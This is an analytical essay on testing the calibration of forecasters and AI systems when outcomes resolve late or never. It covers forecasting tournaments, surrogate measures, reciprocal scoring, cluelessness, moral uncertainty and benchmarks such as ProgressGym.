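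Experts and superforecasters tied overall, but their accuracy differed by topic. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters were further off on AI, and the experts on climate technology. For example, green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. A general tendency to expect slow change would have made forecasts more accurate for hydrogen and less accurate for AI, so the overall result depends partly on how many questions the organisers asked about each topic.

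The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants wasn't consistently more or less worried than the rest.

### What a correlation near zero leaves open

The institute compared short-run accuracy with opinions. Nobody knows yet who was accurate on the questions about 2100, because events haven't settled them, so the comparison can't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions.

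Suppose the right estimate for some catastrophe is 4%. Three skilled forecasters say 3%, 4% and 5%, and three unskilled ones say 0%, 4% and 8%. Both groups average 4%, so the correlation between skill and estimate across these six people is zero, even though the skilled forecasters are on average much closer to the right answer.

A strong correlation wouldn't have settled the matter either. If the best short-run forecasters had all given low estimates of the risk, their skill might have extended to forecasts about 2100, or a habit of expecting little change might have produced both their good scores and their low estimates.

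A modest relationship might also have gone undetected. With 169 people, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure skill well. If only a third of the variation in scores reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and opinion would show up as about 0.14.

The result still matters for using track records to choose between views about 2100, because giving more weight to the people in this group with the best records would hardly have changed the estimates. The institute concludes only that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run views are most credible.

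### How much one outcome can show

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of AI, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Using one person's verdict avoids the need to define AGI. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Suppose the official at first thinks the two groups equally likely to have the better forecast. If Bostrom doesn't affirm it, the superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 99% and the experts 91%. The likelihood ratio is

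$$\frac{0.99}{0.91} \approx 1.09$$

which moves even odds only to about 52 to 48 in favour of the superforecasters. If he does affirm it, the ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the experts, and her confidence in them rises from 50% to 90%.

She will probably learn little from this question before 2030. Averaging the two forecasts gives a 5% chance that he affirms it and a 95% chance that the answer shifts her opinion by only 2 points. To become 90% confident in the superforecasters, she would need about 26 independent questions like this one, all resolving to no.

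Outcomes that both groups considered unlikely are more informative. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI developments that happened. The benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, knowledge of academic subjects, and understanding of long texts, respectively.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
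| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, she could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. But unexpectedly fast AI progress could have produced all four, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone. The outcomes are also evidence about who understood the pace of AI progress, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting a catastrophe.

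### Forecasts that took 25 years to settle

Measuring long-run accuracy directly requires old forecasts with stated probabilities, and very few exist. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores some forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also forecast whether various borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

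The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate columns show the score from assigning every country or border a probability of change equal to the share that changed in that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Horizon | Nuclear weapons: experts | Nuclear weapons: others | Nuclear weapons: base rate | Borders: all forecasters | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
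| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The scores get worse with time partly because more events have happened after 25 years than after 5, which makes the questions harder for everyone. The nuclear experts' error at 25 years was about half that of the base-rate forecast. On borders, expertise made no difference, and the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base-rate forecast's at 5 years but only about an eighth lower at 25.

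In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, the same team measured discrimination separately. The nuclear experts' AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25. For borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The team adopts the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that predictability depends on how regular the causes are. Every country that wants a nuclear bomb has to go through much the same steps, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Treisman gives the effect of economic development on democracy as an example of something that is easier to predict over the long run than the short run.

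So people who understood a regular process at 5 years still understood it at 25. This is the best available evidence that skill can last, but it is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear experts. The team chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and 65% of all forecasts were zero. The study's shortest horizon was also five years, about 20 times as long as the longest in BTF-2.

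History could also have gone differently. The experts gave Iran an average 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years. If Iran had become one, the experts would have looked slightly better. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed, the experts' lead over the others would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02. Nobody knows how close either outcome came to happening.

The participants in 1997 also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, they gave these probabilities:

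| Horizon | Nuclear experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one had used one by 2022, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' forecasts are almost the same for the dates that haven't arrived yet. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who forecasts better can't reduce the uncertainty about 2047 or 2097.

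The experts' better scores are weak evidence. Ten years without nuclear war give a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.87 in their favour, which moves even odds only to about 52 to 48. If war had broken out, the experts would have had the worse average Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock's team recommends a logarithmic score for catastrophes because it penalises forecasters much more severely than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

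Testers can check whether these forecasts are consistent across time horizons without waiting for the outcomes. At a constant rate, a 5% chance over ten years becomes 40% over a century, which is what the experts said. The others' 13% would become 75%, but they said 42%. That mismatch may not be an error, because averages of many people's forecasts need not compound exactly, and someone may have good reason to expect the risk to fall. Testers can put the same question to an AI system at several horizons and ask it to explain any mismatch.

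Older forecasts are even harder to learn from. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, reviewed the record for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found it difficult to learn much of value. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another, from 1967, predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but two sources for the true figure differed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and usually nobody had recorded what a simple method would have predicted at the time. Muehlhauser also notes that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, ran for only one to six months.

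Pastcasting can't easily fill this gap for AI systems. Current models are trained on text about the events of 1997 to 2022, so Tetlock's questions would mainly test their memory. Developers could train a model only on text from before 1997, but it would have much less to learn from, and its results might be weak evidence about the system the official uses.

### Indicators agreed in advance

One substitute for a distant outcome is an earlier event about which people who disagree on that outcome make different predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance and the sceptical group 0.12%. Together, they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

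Suppose the concerned group gives some event a 60% chance of happening by 2030 and the sceptics give it 20%. An official who at first trusts both groups equally puts the risk of catastrophe at about 10%. If the event happens, she now favours the concerned group by 3 to 1, and her estimate rises to about 15%. If it doesn't, she favours the sceptics by 2 to 1, and her estimate falls to about 7%.

Such questions are hard to find. Morris, writing with the institute about the 2022 tournament, reports that experts and superforecasters often agreed on short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to foreshadow. If both groups give an event a 40% chance, its outcome gives no reason to trust one group over the other, however important the event seems.

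The method also assumes that a group's short-run forecast follows from its view of the long run. If the concerned group expected faster progress in AI only because its members worked in the field, a correct forecast would be little evidence that they were right about catastrophe. The participants judge how the event in 2030 bears on the outcome in 2100, and nobody can test that judgment before 2100.

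Agreeing on the indicators in advance at least makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Tetlock's team wants opposing schools to say beforehand how much each possible result would change their minds, and wants reviewers to mark down anyone who backs out without a testable reason. Testers can get the same commitment from an AI system by asking how likely it thinks the catastrophe is if the event happens and if it doesn't. In 2030 they can ask for its estimate again and check whether it changed as the system said it would. This tests whether the system responds consistently to evidence, but it doesn't show whether the original estimate was accurate.

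### Statistical surrogates for late outcomes

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure something that changes earlier, such as blood pressure instead of deaths from stroke. Statisticians call the early measure a surrogate. Unlike an agreed indicator, a surrogate depends on past data to link it to the late outcome.

Suppose the labour ministry wants to know how a training scheme will affect employment in 20 years. In old data, 50% of people who had a job one year after leaving a training course also had one 20 years later, compared with 30% of those who didn't. A randomised trial of the new scheme raises employment after one year from 40% to 60%. If the old relationship still holds, the scheme will raise employment in 20 years by

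$$(0.60-0.40)\times(0.50-0.30)=0.04$$

or 4 percentage points.

For this to be right, the scheme must affect later employment only through employment after one year. If $A$ says whether someone took part, $S$ is the surrogate and $Y$ the late outcome, statisticians write this as

$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S)$$

The condition fails if the scheme places people quickly in jobs with no prospects, or if it teaches skills that help them only after ten years. The data must also show the effect of having a job after one year, not merely that capable people tend to have jobs at both times. And the relationship must not have changed since the old data were collected, which is a strong assumption about a labour market over 20 years.

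A surrogate can even improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Doctors once gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, did suppress them. But in a large American trial in the late 1980s, patients who took these drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

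Researchers can reduce the danger by combining several surrogates, such as employment, wages and qualifications, which makes them less likely to miss a way the scheme works. Testers could then ask an AI system to forecast the one-year results and score its confidence in the usual way. That score would measure how well the system forecast the surrogates, but the conversion to 20-year results would depend entirely on the old data. There are no old data from which to estimate a conversion for human extinction.

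### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Another method, reciprocal scoring, scores forecasters on how close they come to the median forecast of another skilled group, so it doesn't need an event to check forecasts against. If everyone expects the other group to think carefully and report honestly, the best way to predict its answer may be to work out the right answer. Morris describes a similar plan for policy, in which two teams with strong track records each predict how the other would rank the options.

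The method rewards accuracy only if the other group's answers follow the truth. Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance but expects the other group to give the conventional figure of 3%. She then expects a penalty of 0 if she says 3% and 0.0049 if she says 10%. If everyone reasons like this, they will all say 3% even if each privately believes 10%.

The organisers also have to choose which group's forecasts to use as the standard for scoring. In the dispute about AI, a forecaster scored on how closely they match the concerned group should say 20%, while one scored on how closely they match the sceptics should say 0.12%. This method can't show which group is right, though that is the main thing the official wants to know. Using AI systems on both sides would make the scoring quick and cheap, but systems that have learned from much the same text can predict each other's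 mistakes as easily as each other's insights.

### Two AI systems on the year 2040

In July 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI forecasters about a project to end the common cold and similar infections, specifically how likely Americans were to catch colds half as often by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7% and Preseen's estimated 8.8%. A human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. Alexander found the agreement encouraging but said that, ideally, one would wait until 2040 and see.

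Agreement is reassuring about some errors. Each forecast can be written as

$$x_i = t + s + e_i$$

where $t$ is the probability that an ideally informed forecaster would give, $s$ is an error that all the forecasters share, and $e_i$ is an error of one forecaster's own. Subtracting one forecast from another leaves $e_1-e_2$. The close match between 7% and 8.8% therefore suggests that the individual errors were small, but the shared error cancels out and could be any size.

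FutureSearch's system relied on facts that the other forecasters probably found too: 50 years of failed vaccine research, the large number of viruses that cause colds, and the difficulty of persuading people to use a nasal spray every day. But these facts are all about the past, and the system qualified its conclusion by calling the goal extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If that acceleration comes, all three forecasts could be too low for the same reason.

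Waiting until 2040 may not settle the question either. According to FutureSearch's system, the United States does not routinely count colds across the whole population, and the pandemic distorted the figures from recent years.

Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on activity in data centres. FutureSearch's system gave this a 1% chance and Preseen's 2.2%. This time Alexander, who supports efforts to bring about such a treaty, didn't accept the answer. He decided that the question was probably outside the range in which AI forecasters are good. He admits that this is "a bad look", because he rejected the systems the first time they seriously challenged his views. He may still be right about the range, since their records come mostly from questions about elections, wars and prices in the near future. The systems' agreement doesn't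 help to decide this, because they agreed about as closely on the treaty as on the cold.

### Consequences that nobody can add up

Some philosophers think the difficulty goes much deeper than long waits. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea of the total consequences of their actions. He imagined a bandit in Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. One of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, or what other people would have done if she had died and Hitler had never been born.

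Much smaller acts have similar effects. A rail strike changes when thousands of people get home. Some couples then conceive at a different moment, so a different child is born. These children affect other people and have children of their own, and after a few centuries hardly anyone alive would have existed without the strike. The good and bad that these people do will greatly outweigh the lost wages and missed appointments. Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If he is correct, consequentialists can hardly ever know which act is right.

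An act's effects on who gets born don't fade over time, though other effects, such as a late train, may. The old reply that an act's effects die away is therefore not true of all of them.

Consequentialists more often reply that the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. The strike could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so could the absence of a strike, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. Let $v$ be the foreseeable benefit of avoiding the strike, and let $R$ be the difference that all the unforeseeable effects make. If $R$ is as likely to be good as bad, its expected value is zero and

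$$E[v+R] = v$$

so the ministry should be guided by the benefit it can foresee. Lenman objected that having no evidence isn't the same as having evidence that two possibilities are equally likely. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely can lead to contradictions if people do it everywhere, but defends it in cases like this, where the reasons on each side match exactly. She calls such cases simple cluelessness.

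This reply may justify the decision, but a system could rightly recommend the pay offer and still be almost completely unsure that it will turn out for the best. Suppose the unforeseeable effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation 1,000 times as large as the foreseeable benefit. The chance that avoiding the strike has better total consequences is then about 50.04%. If the system reports 80% confidence that the offer is the best option, that figure must refer to something narrower than total consequences, such as the effects on wages, fares and strikes over the next five years. The official can ask the system to specify what the figure covers.

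Greaves considers other cases more troubling. Mosquito nets save children from malaria, but they also affect how many people there will be in the future. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good for later generations, and others that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they may not cancel out, and people don't know how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Much government policy raises the same problem, including decisions about pensions, energy and railways.

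Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A system using this approach might say that the chance of a good long-run effect is between 30% and 70%. That could be the most honest answer, but graders would have to turn the range into one number before they could use the Brier score. If the test required a single number, the system would also learn to give one.

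Lenman instead thought that morality can't be mainly about total consequences, and that people should give weight to reasons they can grasp, such as the harm they would do to someone in front of them. Some consequentialists answer that their theory is about what makes an act right, and that people may need other rules to help them choose. Others look for acts with lasting, predictable effects, and many of them name the prevention of human extinction. But to know how much good a policy would do by helping to prevent extinction, they need estimates of the risk with and without it, and the 169 participants in 2022 could not agree on such estimates.

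## Ethical and conceptual judgments that no event settles

During an epidemic, a health minister asks the system whether to close the schools for a month. It estimates that closing them would save 60 lives and cause 10,000 children to miss a month of school. It recommends closing them, with 80% confidence.

Testers can check forecasts like the 60 lives saved, at least roughly, by comparing districts that closed their schools with similar districts that didn't. The recommendation also depends on the judgment that one life is worth at least 167 child-months of school (10,000 child-months divided by 60 lives). No study of epidemics or schools can show whether that judgment is true.

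Let $w$ be the number of child-months of school that one life is worth, and $L$ the number of lives that closing the schools would save. Closing them is then the better choice if

$$L \times w > 10{,}000$$

Suppose the health minister puts $w$ at 100 and the education minister puts it at 500. The health minister would close the schools only to save more than 100 lives, while the education minister would close them to save more than 20. They disagree about the closure although both accept the estimate of 60. New facts could still end the dispute, because both would keep the schools open if closing them saved 10 lives, and both would close them to save 150. But if the true figure is between 20 and 100, they would still disagree even with a perfect forecast.

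Economists might try to turn $w$ into a factual question by expressing both sides in years of healthy life. If the 60 people would each live another 8 years, closing the schools saves 480 years. If missing a month of school eventually takes two weeks of healthy life from a child, closing them loses about 385 years. Researchers could, in principle, test both figures. But the comparison assumes that a year is worth the same to an old person as to a child, that it is fair to take years from one group to give them to another, and that school matters only through its effect on health. A minister could reject any of these assumptions without being wrong about a fact.

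The system's 80% combines its confidence in a factual claim with its confidence in a value judgment. Suppose closing the schools saves either 60 lives or none, and is right only if it saves 60 and a life is worth more than 167 child-months. If the two claims are independent, the system could reach 80% by being 80% sure of the fact and certain of the value judgment, certain of the fact and 80% sure of the value judgment, or about 89% sure of each. A good forecasting record supports only its confidence in the fact, so the minister should ask for the two probabilities separately. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) notes that philosophers who study moral uncertainty also distinguish doubts about the facts from doubts about the moral principle.

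### When a choice turns out badly or well

If the minister closes the schools and the virus then dies out by itself, that doesn't show she chose wrongly. In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which the right choice on the evidence isn't the one that turns out best. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without curing it. Of two other drugs, B and C, one would cure him and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe drug A, although she knows that another drug would turn out better. A tester who counted a choice as right only if it had the best outcome would mark her wrong every time and, because she is fully confident in drug A, would give her the worst possible Brier score.

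A system can be almost certain that closing the schools is right on present evidence, while giving only a 55% chance that closing them will turn out better than keeping them open. If it reports 80% confidence in closing them, users need to know which of these two claims the figure refers to.

Some philosophers think outcomes do affect whether a choice is right. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel started the modern debate on moral luck in 1976 by discussing how people praise and blame one another for things that depend partly on chance. For example, people blame a careless driver far more if a child happens to run in front of the car. Outcome bias may explain some of this, but Nagel doubted that people could stop judging by results, since nearly everything anyone does depends on luck in some way.

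Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to work in Tahiti. He argued that only success could justify this choice to the painter himself, who couldn't know beforehand whether he would succeed. On that view, painting great pictures later would help to settle whether the choice was justified, but someone would have to judge whether the pictures were great. Likewise, even if the number of lives saved affects whether the minister's choice was justified, someone still has to weigh those lives against the lost schooling.

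### Later moral opinion as an answer key

Many people once defended slavery, and almost nobody does now. If moral opinion tends to improve, testers could ask an AI system moral questions and score its answers against the opinions of later generations.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *ProgressGym*, on this idea. They further trained versions of the language model Llama 3 on books, newspapers and legal texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, so that each model could represent the people of its century. They then used 5,104 questions to summarize each model's values as 19 numbers. In one task, an algorithm receives each century's preferences in turn and adjusts an AI model's values. The score measures how similar the adjusted values are to those of later centuries.

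The score is the sum, over each later century, of the greatest similarity found from that century onwards, so more distant centuries count for more. If a model's similarity to three successive centuries is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it scores $0.9+0.9+0.9=2.7$. If the order is reversed, it scores $0.9+0.8+0.7=2.4$. The task doesn't require any probability estimates, so the score measures how well an algorithm anticipates values but doesn't test its confidence.

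The results depended on the training method. With one, a model that only adopted the current century's values scored 31.7, while models that extrapolated past changes scored at most 31.3. With another, the best extrapolating model scored 29.5, while the best model that only adopted current values scored 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say that their stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. There was also leakage, because Llama 3 had learned from modern text before the team trained it on medieval books.

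Models trained only on old text avoid this problem. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts published before 1930, to study how talking to it changes people's views of the past. Other researchers want to know whether such models can predict later changes in society. Testers could ask Talkie how likely it is that most Americans will approve of marriage between black and white people by 2020. Gallup found that approval rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. With enough questions like this, testers could measure Talkie's calibration on later opinion. Yakura and colleagues warn that a conversation with such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

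Current models do poorly even on changes that have already happened. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with about two decades of World Values Survey data from 40 countries. The models generally placed a country close to its latest survey results, but their estimates lagged by several years. They captured only part of the change and rarely reproduced reversals.

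Opinion is also hard to use as an answer key because it can reverse, so the answer depends on when testers check. In 1900, no American state had a law allowing the forced sterilisation of people considered unfit, but about thirty did by the late 1930s. A system that endorsed such laws in 1900 would have looked far-sighted in 1935 and appalling in 2000. Qiu's team made no assumption about which direction counts as progress, so a system would score well for anticipating a change for the worse.

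On one relativist view, an act is right if the society in question accepts it. Opinion in 2100 would then settle what is right in 2100, but not whether the minister should close the schools now. Others think opinion tends to move towards moral truth. If so, later opinion is evidence of that truth. Suppose opinion ends up on the right side of a question 70% of the time, however confident the system is in its forecast. As with a reward model whose raters are sometimes wrong, a calibrated 80% chance that later generations will approve of school closures then means only a 62% chance that closures are right. But nobody can measure that 70% rate without already knowing which changes of opinion were improvements.

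AI systems may also influence the opinions they predict. Qiu's team built the benchmark because they worried that widely used systems could reinforce today's values, including the mistaken ones. If a system persuades enough people to share its views, later opinion will seem to confirm those views.

### Waiting for a better judge

Testers could instead have a future AI grade the judgment. For example, a system recommends a strategy today, and in ten years the AI evaluator that people then trust most grades the strategy. Meanwhile, other systems forecast the grade, and testers score their forecasts once the grade is known. Testers could also wait until an evaluator meets a standard they agreed on in advance, rather than fix a date.

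This turns an unresolvable judgment into a question with a rule for settling it. It could work well for the factual side of strategic advice, because the evaluator would know what happened next and might estimate the effects of, say, a school closure better than anyone can now. The evaluator would need instructions to judge the decision on the evidence available when it was made.

However, the evaluator needs a value for $w$ to decide whether the closure was worth it. If the minister sets that value in advance, the grade depends only on facts, and forecasting it is a useful test. If the evaluator chooses the value, the forecasters must predict what a future AI will think a life is worth, and they could predict this perfectly even if the AI is wrong. People may also trust an evaluator because it is persuasive or tells them what they like to hear. If developers trained the evaluator on the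 writings of today's systems, it may agree with those systems for that reason alone.

Comparing successive evaluators could reveal some of the errors. Suppose two evaluators give opposite verdicts on 30% of past decisions. If each verdict is either right or wrong, one evaluator must be wrong in each of these cases, so their average error rate is at least 15%. Agreement would again be only weak evidence that the evaluators are right. Testers could start now by asking this year's models and last year's to grade the same set of past decisions.

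### Matching the spread of human judgments

Other researchers use current disagreement among people as the target for a model's confidence. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained small language models to judge whether a text was sarcastic, positive or offensive, and to state their confidence. Part of the reward was 1 minus the gap between the model's probability and the share of human annotators who chose the same label. If four out of five annotators called a post offensive, this part of the reward was highest when the model gave that label 80%.

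One of these models had an average gap of 16 percentage points on offensiveness, compared with 20 points after ordinary training on majority labels. The gap was 15 points instead of 22 on sarcasm, and 15 instead of 25 on sentiment. Accuracy was no lower. Some of the remaining gap is probably chance, because each text had only three to six annotators. Even a model that correctly estimates that 60% of people find a post offensive will differ from the share among five randomly chosen people by about 17 points on average.

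Lu and colleagues also trained the model on one task and tested it on another. This achieved between 23% and 57% of the reduction in the gap that came from training directly on the second task. So the ability to anticipate disagreement partly carried over, at least between tasks that all involve judging the tone of a short text.

Models tend to be much more one-sided than people on moral questions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models choosing which patient should receive a kidney tended to settle on one recommendation even where people persistently disagreed. Training on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, but they still didn't fully learn when indecision was appropriate. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in Claude 4.5 and GPT models, including on questions where their preferences differed from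 most people's.

Researchers measure a model's uncertainty in different ways. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) describes a test that puts each dilemma to a model as many times as there are human judgments, then compares the share of responses from each that find the act acceptable. If 60 of 100 people accept it and the model accepts it in 95 of 100 runs, the gap is 35 points. But the model's 95% rate measures how consistently it answers, which may differ from the confidence it would state. Daryani and colleagues instead asked models to estimate the whole distribution of answers, because variation between a model's runs doesn't necessarily match variation between people.

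Disagreement in a group differs from uncertainty in a person. Suppose half of a group of 100 people are certain that the schools should close and half are certain that they shouldn't, while everyone in another group is undecided and answers by tossing a coin. The answers in both groups would split about evenly. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* distinguishes moral uncertainty, which involves competing views within one person, from the question of how to respond to other people's confidence.

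A split in opinion also doesn't show how likely either side is to be right, because one side may have its facts wrong. People may even agree on something terrible. A system that matched the opinions of 18th-century slave owners would have been confident that slavery was acceptable. The result depends on whom the researchers ask, and surveys on school closures usually leave out children.

A system that agrees with most people may do so for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral grounds that models and people give for their judgments, and says the difference is "not a moral error score". Suppose a model objects to lying to a patient because lying breaks a rule, while most people object because the lie harms her. They will disagree about a lie that does no harm.

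Human disagreement is still a sensible target when the minister wants to know how people will receive her decision. It can also help her spot overconfidence. If a system is 95% sure of a judgment that divides well-informed people evenly, she can ask what the half who disagree with it have missed.

### What "80% confident" means in ethics

The system's confidence can transfer from forecasts to ethics only if its ethical claims can be right or wrong, and philosophers disagree about what would make them so. The table shows what the 80% could mean on four views. The last two are forms of anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think and feel.

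| View of ethics | Meaning of "80% confident that closing the schools is right" | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | An 80% chance that closing them is right, whatever anyone thinks | No observable event |
| Idealised reflection | An 80% chance that certain people would favour closing them if they knew all the facts and had thought everything through | In part, how people's views change as they learn and discuss more |
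| Error theory | A mistaken belief, because nothing is ever morally right or wrong | Nothing, but the correct probability is zero |
| Non-cognitivism | A feature of the speaker's attitudes, or a belief connected with them | It depends on the version |

Realists have the simplest account because they can treat moral confidence like any other confidence. Bykvist and Olson point out in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* that anyone who regards moral judgments as beliefs can also define complete certainty as believing a claim to degree 1 and its negation to degree 0. Calibration then has a clear meaning, but nobody can count how many of the claims are true.

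According to error theory, no act is really right or wrong. A system that gives this theory even a 10% chance of being true can't consistently be more than 90% sure that torturing children for fun is wrong. Testers can avoid this problem by asking how confident the system is on the assumption that some acts really are right and others wrong.

Idealised reflection brings ethics closer to forecasting than the other three views do. Before a vote on school closures, testers could ask an AI how likely it is that most of 300 randomly chosen citizens will favour closing the schools after a weekend of hearing evidence and debating it. This is an ordinary forecasting question, but the citizens would still be far from knowing all the facts after a weekend, and people with different starting points might never agree, however long they talked.

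Philosophers also disagree about what ideal reflection is. Michael Smith holds that to judge an act desirable is to think that a fully informed version of yourself with coherent desires would advise you to do it. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, objects that a fully informed adviser might be jaded, and that some people would insist on an altruistic adviser. He cites Richard Holton's example of the Muggletonians, a religious sect who considered reason and knowledge harmful and so wouldn't have wanted advice from fully informed versions of themselves.

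Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments express states more like desires than beliefs. Smith argues that this view can't account for moral confidence. A person can be almost certain that breaking a small promise is slightly wrong. She can also be only half sure that eating meat is wrong, but think that if it is wrong, it is gravely wrong. Her judgments differ in certainty, in importance, and in how easily a new argument would change them. According to Smith, desires have only two features that could represent these three differences, their strength and how stable that strength is. Stability can represent how easily a judgment changes, but strength can't represent both certainty and importance.

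Ridge replies that a moral judgment can combine an attitude with a belief. The speaker approves of following the advice of a certain kind of adviser, and believes that such an adviser would recommend closing the schools. The 80% is then ordinary confidence in that belief. This account doesn't explain how she could be unsure which kind of adviser to approve of. Ridge thinks this problem affects few cases, and doubts that certainty makes sense in them. But the two ministers' dispute about the value of a life may be one of those cases, if each approves of a different kind of adviser.

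Bykvist and Olson say they have found serious problems in a later version of Ridge's theory. In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) argues that some kinds of non-cognitivism can meet Smith's challenge. *Attitudinal ambivalence* instead explains moral doubt as the degree to which someone has conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. On that account, a minister who strongly wants both to protect the sick and to keep children in school would be in doubt even if she knew every relevant fact. It isn't obvious that her doubt would be a probability, so a Brier score might have nothing to measure.

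Even when moral probabilities are well defined, it isn't clear how to act on them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in an influential approach, recommend weighting the value each moral view assigns to an option by how credible that view is. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a life is worth 100 child-months of school and a 40% chance that it is worth 500. The table shows the net value of closing the schools, first in child-months and then in lives.

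| Unit | If a life is worth 100 child-months | If a life is worth 500 child-months | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-months | −4,000 | +20,000 | +5,600 |
| Lives | −40 | +40 | −8 |

The average favours closing the schools when measured in child-months but keeping them open when measured in lives, even though the facts and probabilities are the same. The unit determines how the two views compare, and no event can show which unit is right.

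### Facts that no event reveals

No event can settle some questions outside ethics either, though they may well have a true answer. For example, do stars that have moved out of the visible universe still exist? Other such questions concern how to reason about evidence that everyone accepts.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a volunteer to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. Some philosophers say that whenever she wakes, her confidence that the coin landed heads should be a third, and others say it should be a half.

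Running the experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because the philosophers agree on what the results will be but disagree about which count matters. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 heads and 500 tails, and so about 1,500 awakenings, of which about 500 follow heads. The perfectly calibrated probability of heads is therefore a third if testers count awakenings and a half if they count coin tosses.

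Much conceptual research is easier to test than ethics. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith contrasts philosophy with futurism, political argument and the case for a new technology's safety. In those fields, the problem is mostly that evidence comes too late. Testers can meanwhile grade shorter-term or older forecasts, or check similar safety arguments about less dangerous systems. Philosophy, and ethics above all, never provides this kind of feedback. Carlsmith adds that even if philosophers eventually agree, whether they are right is a separate question.

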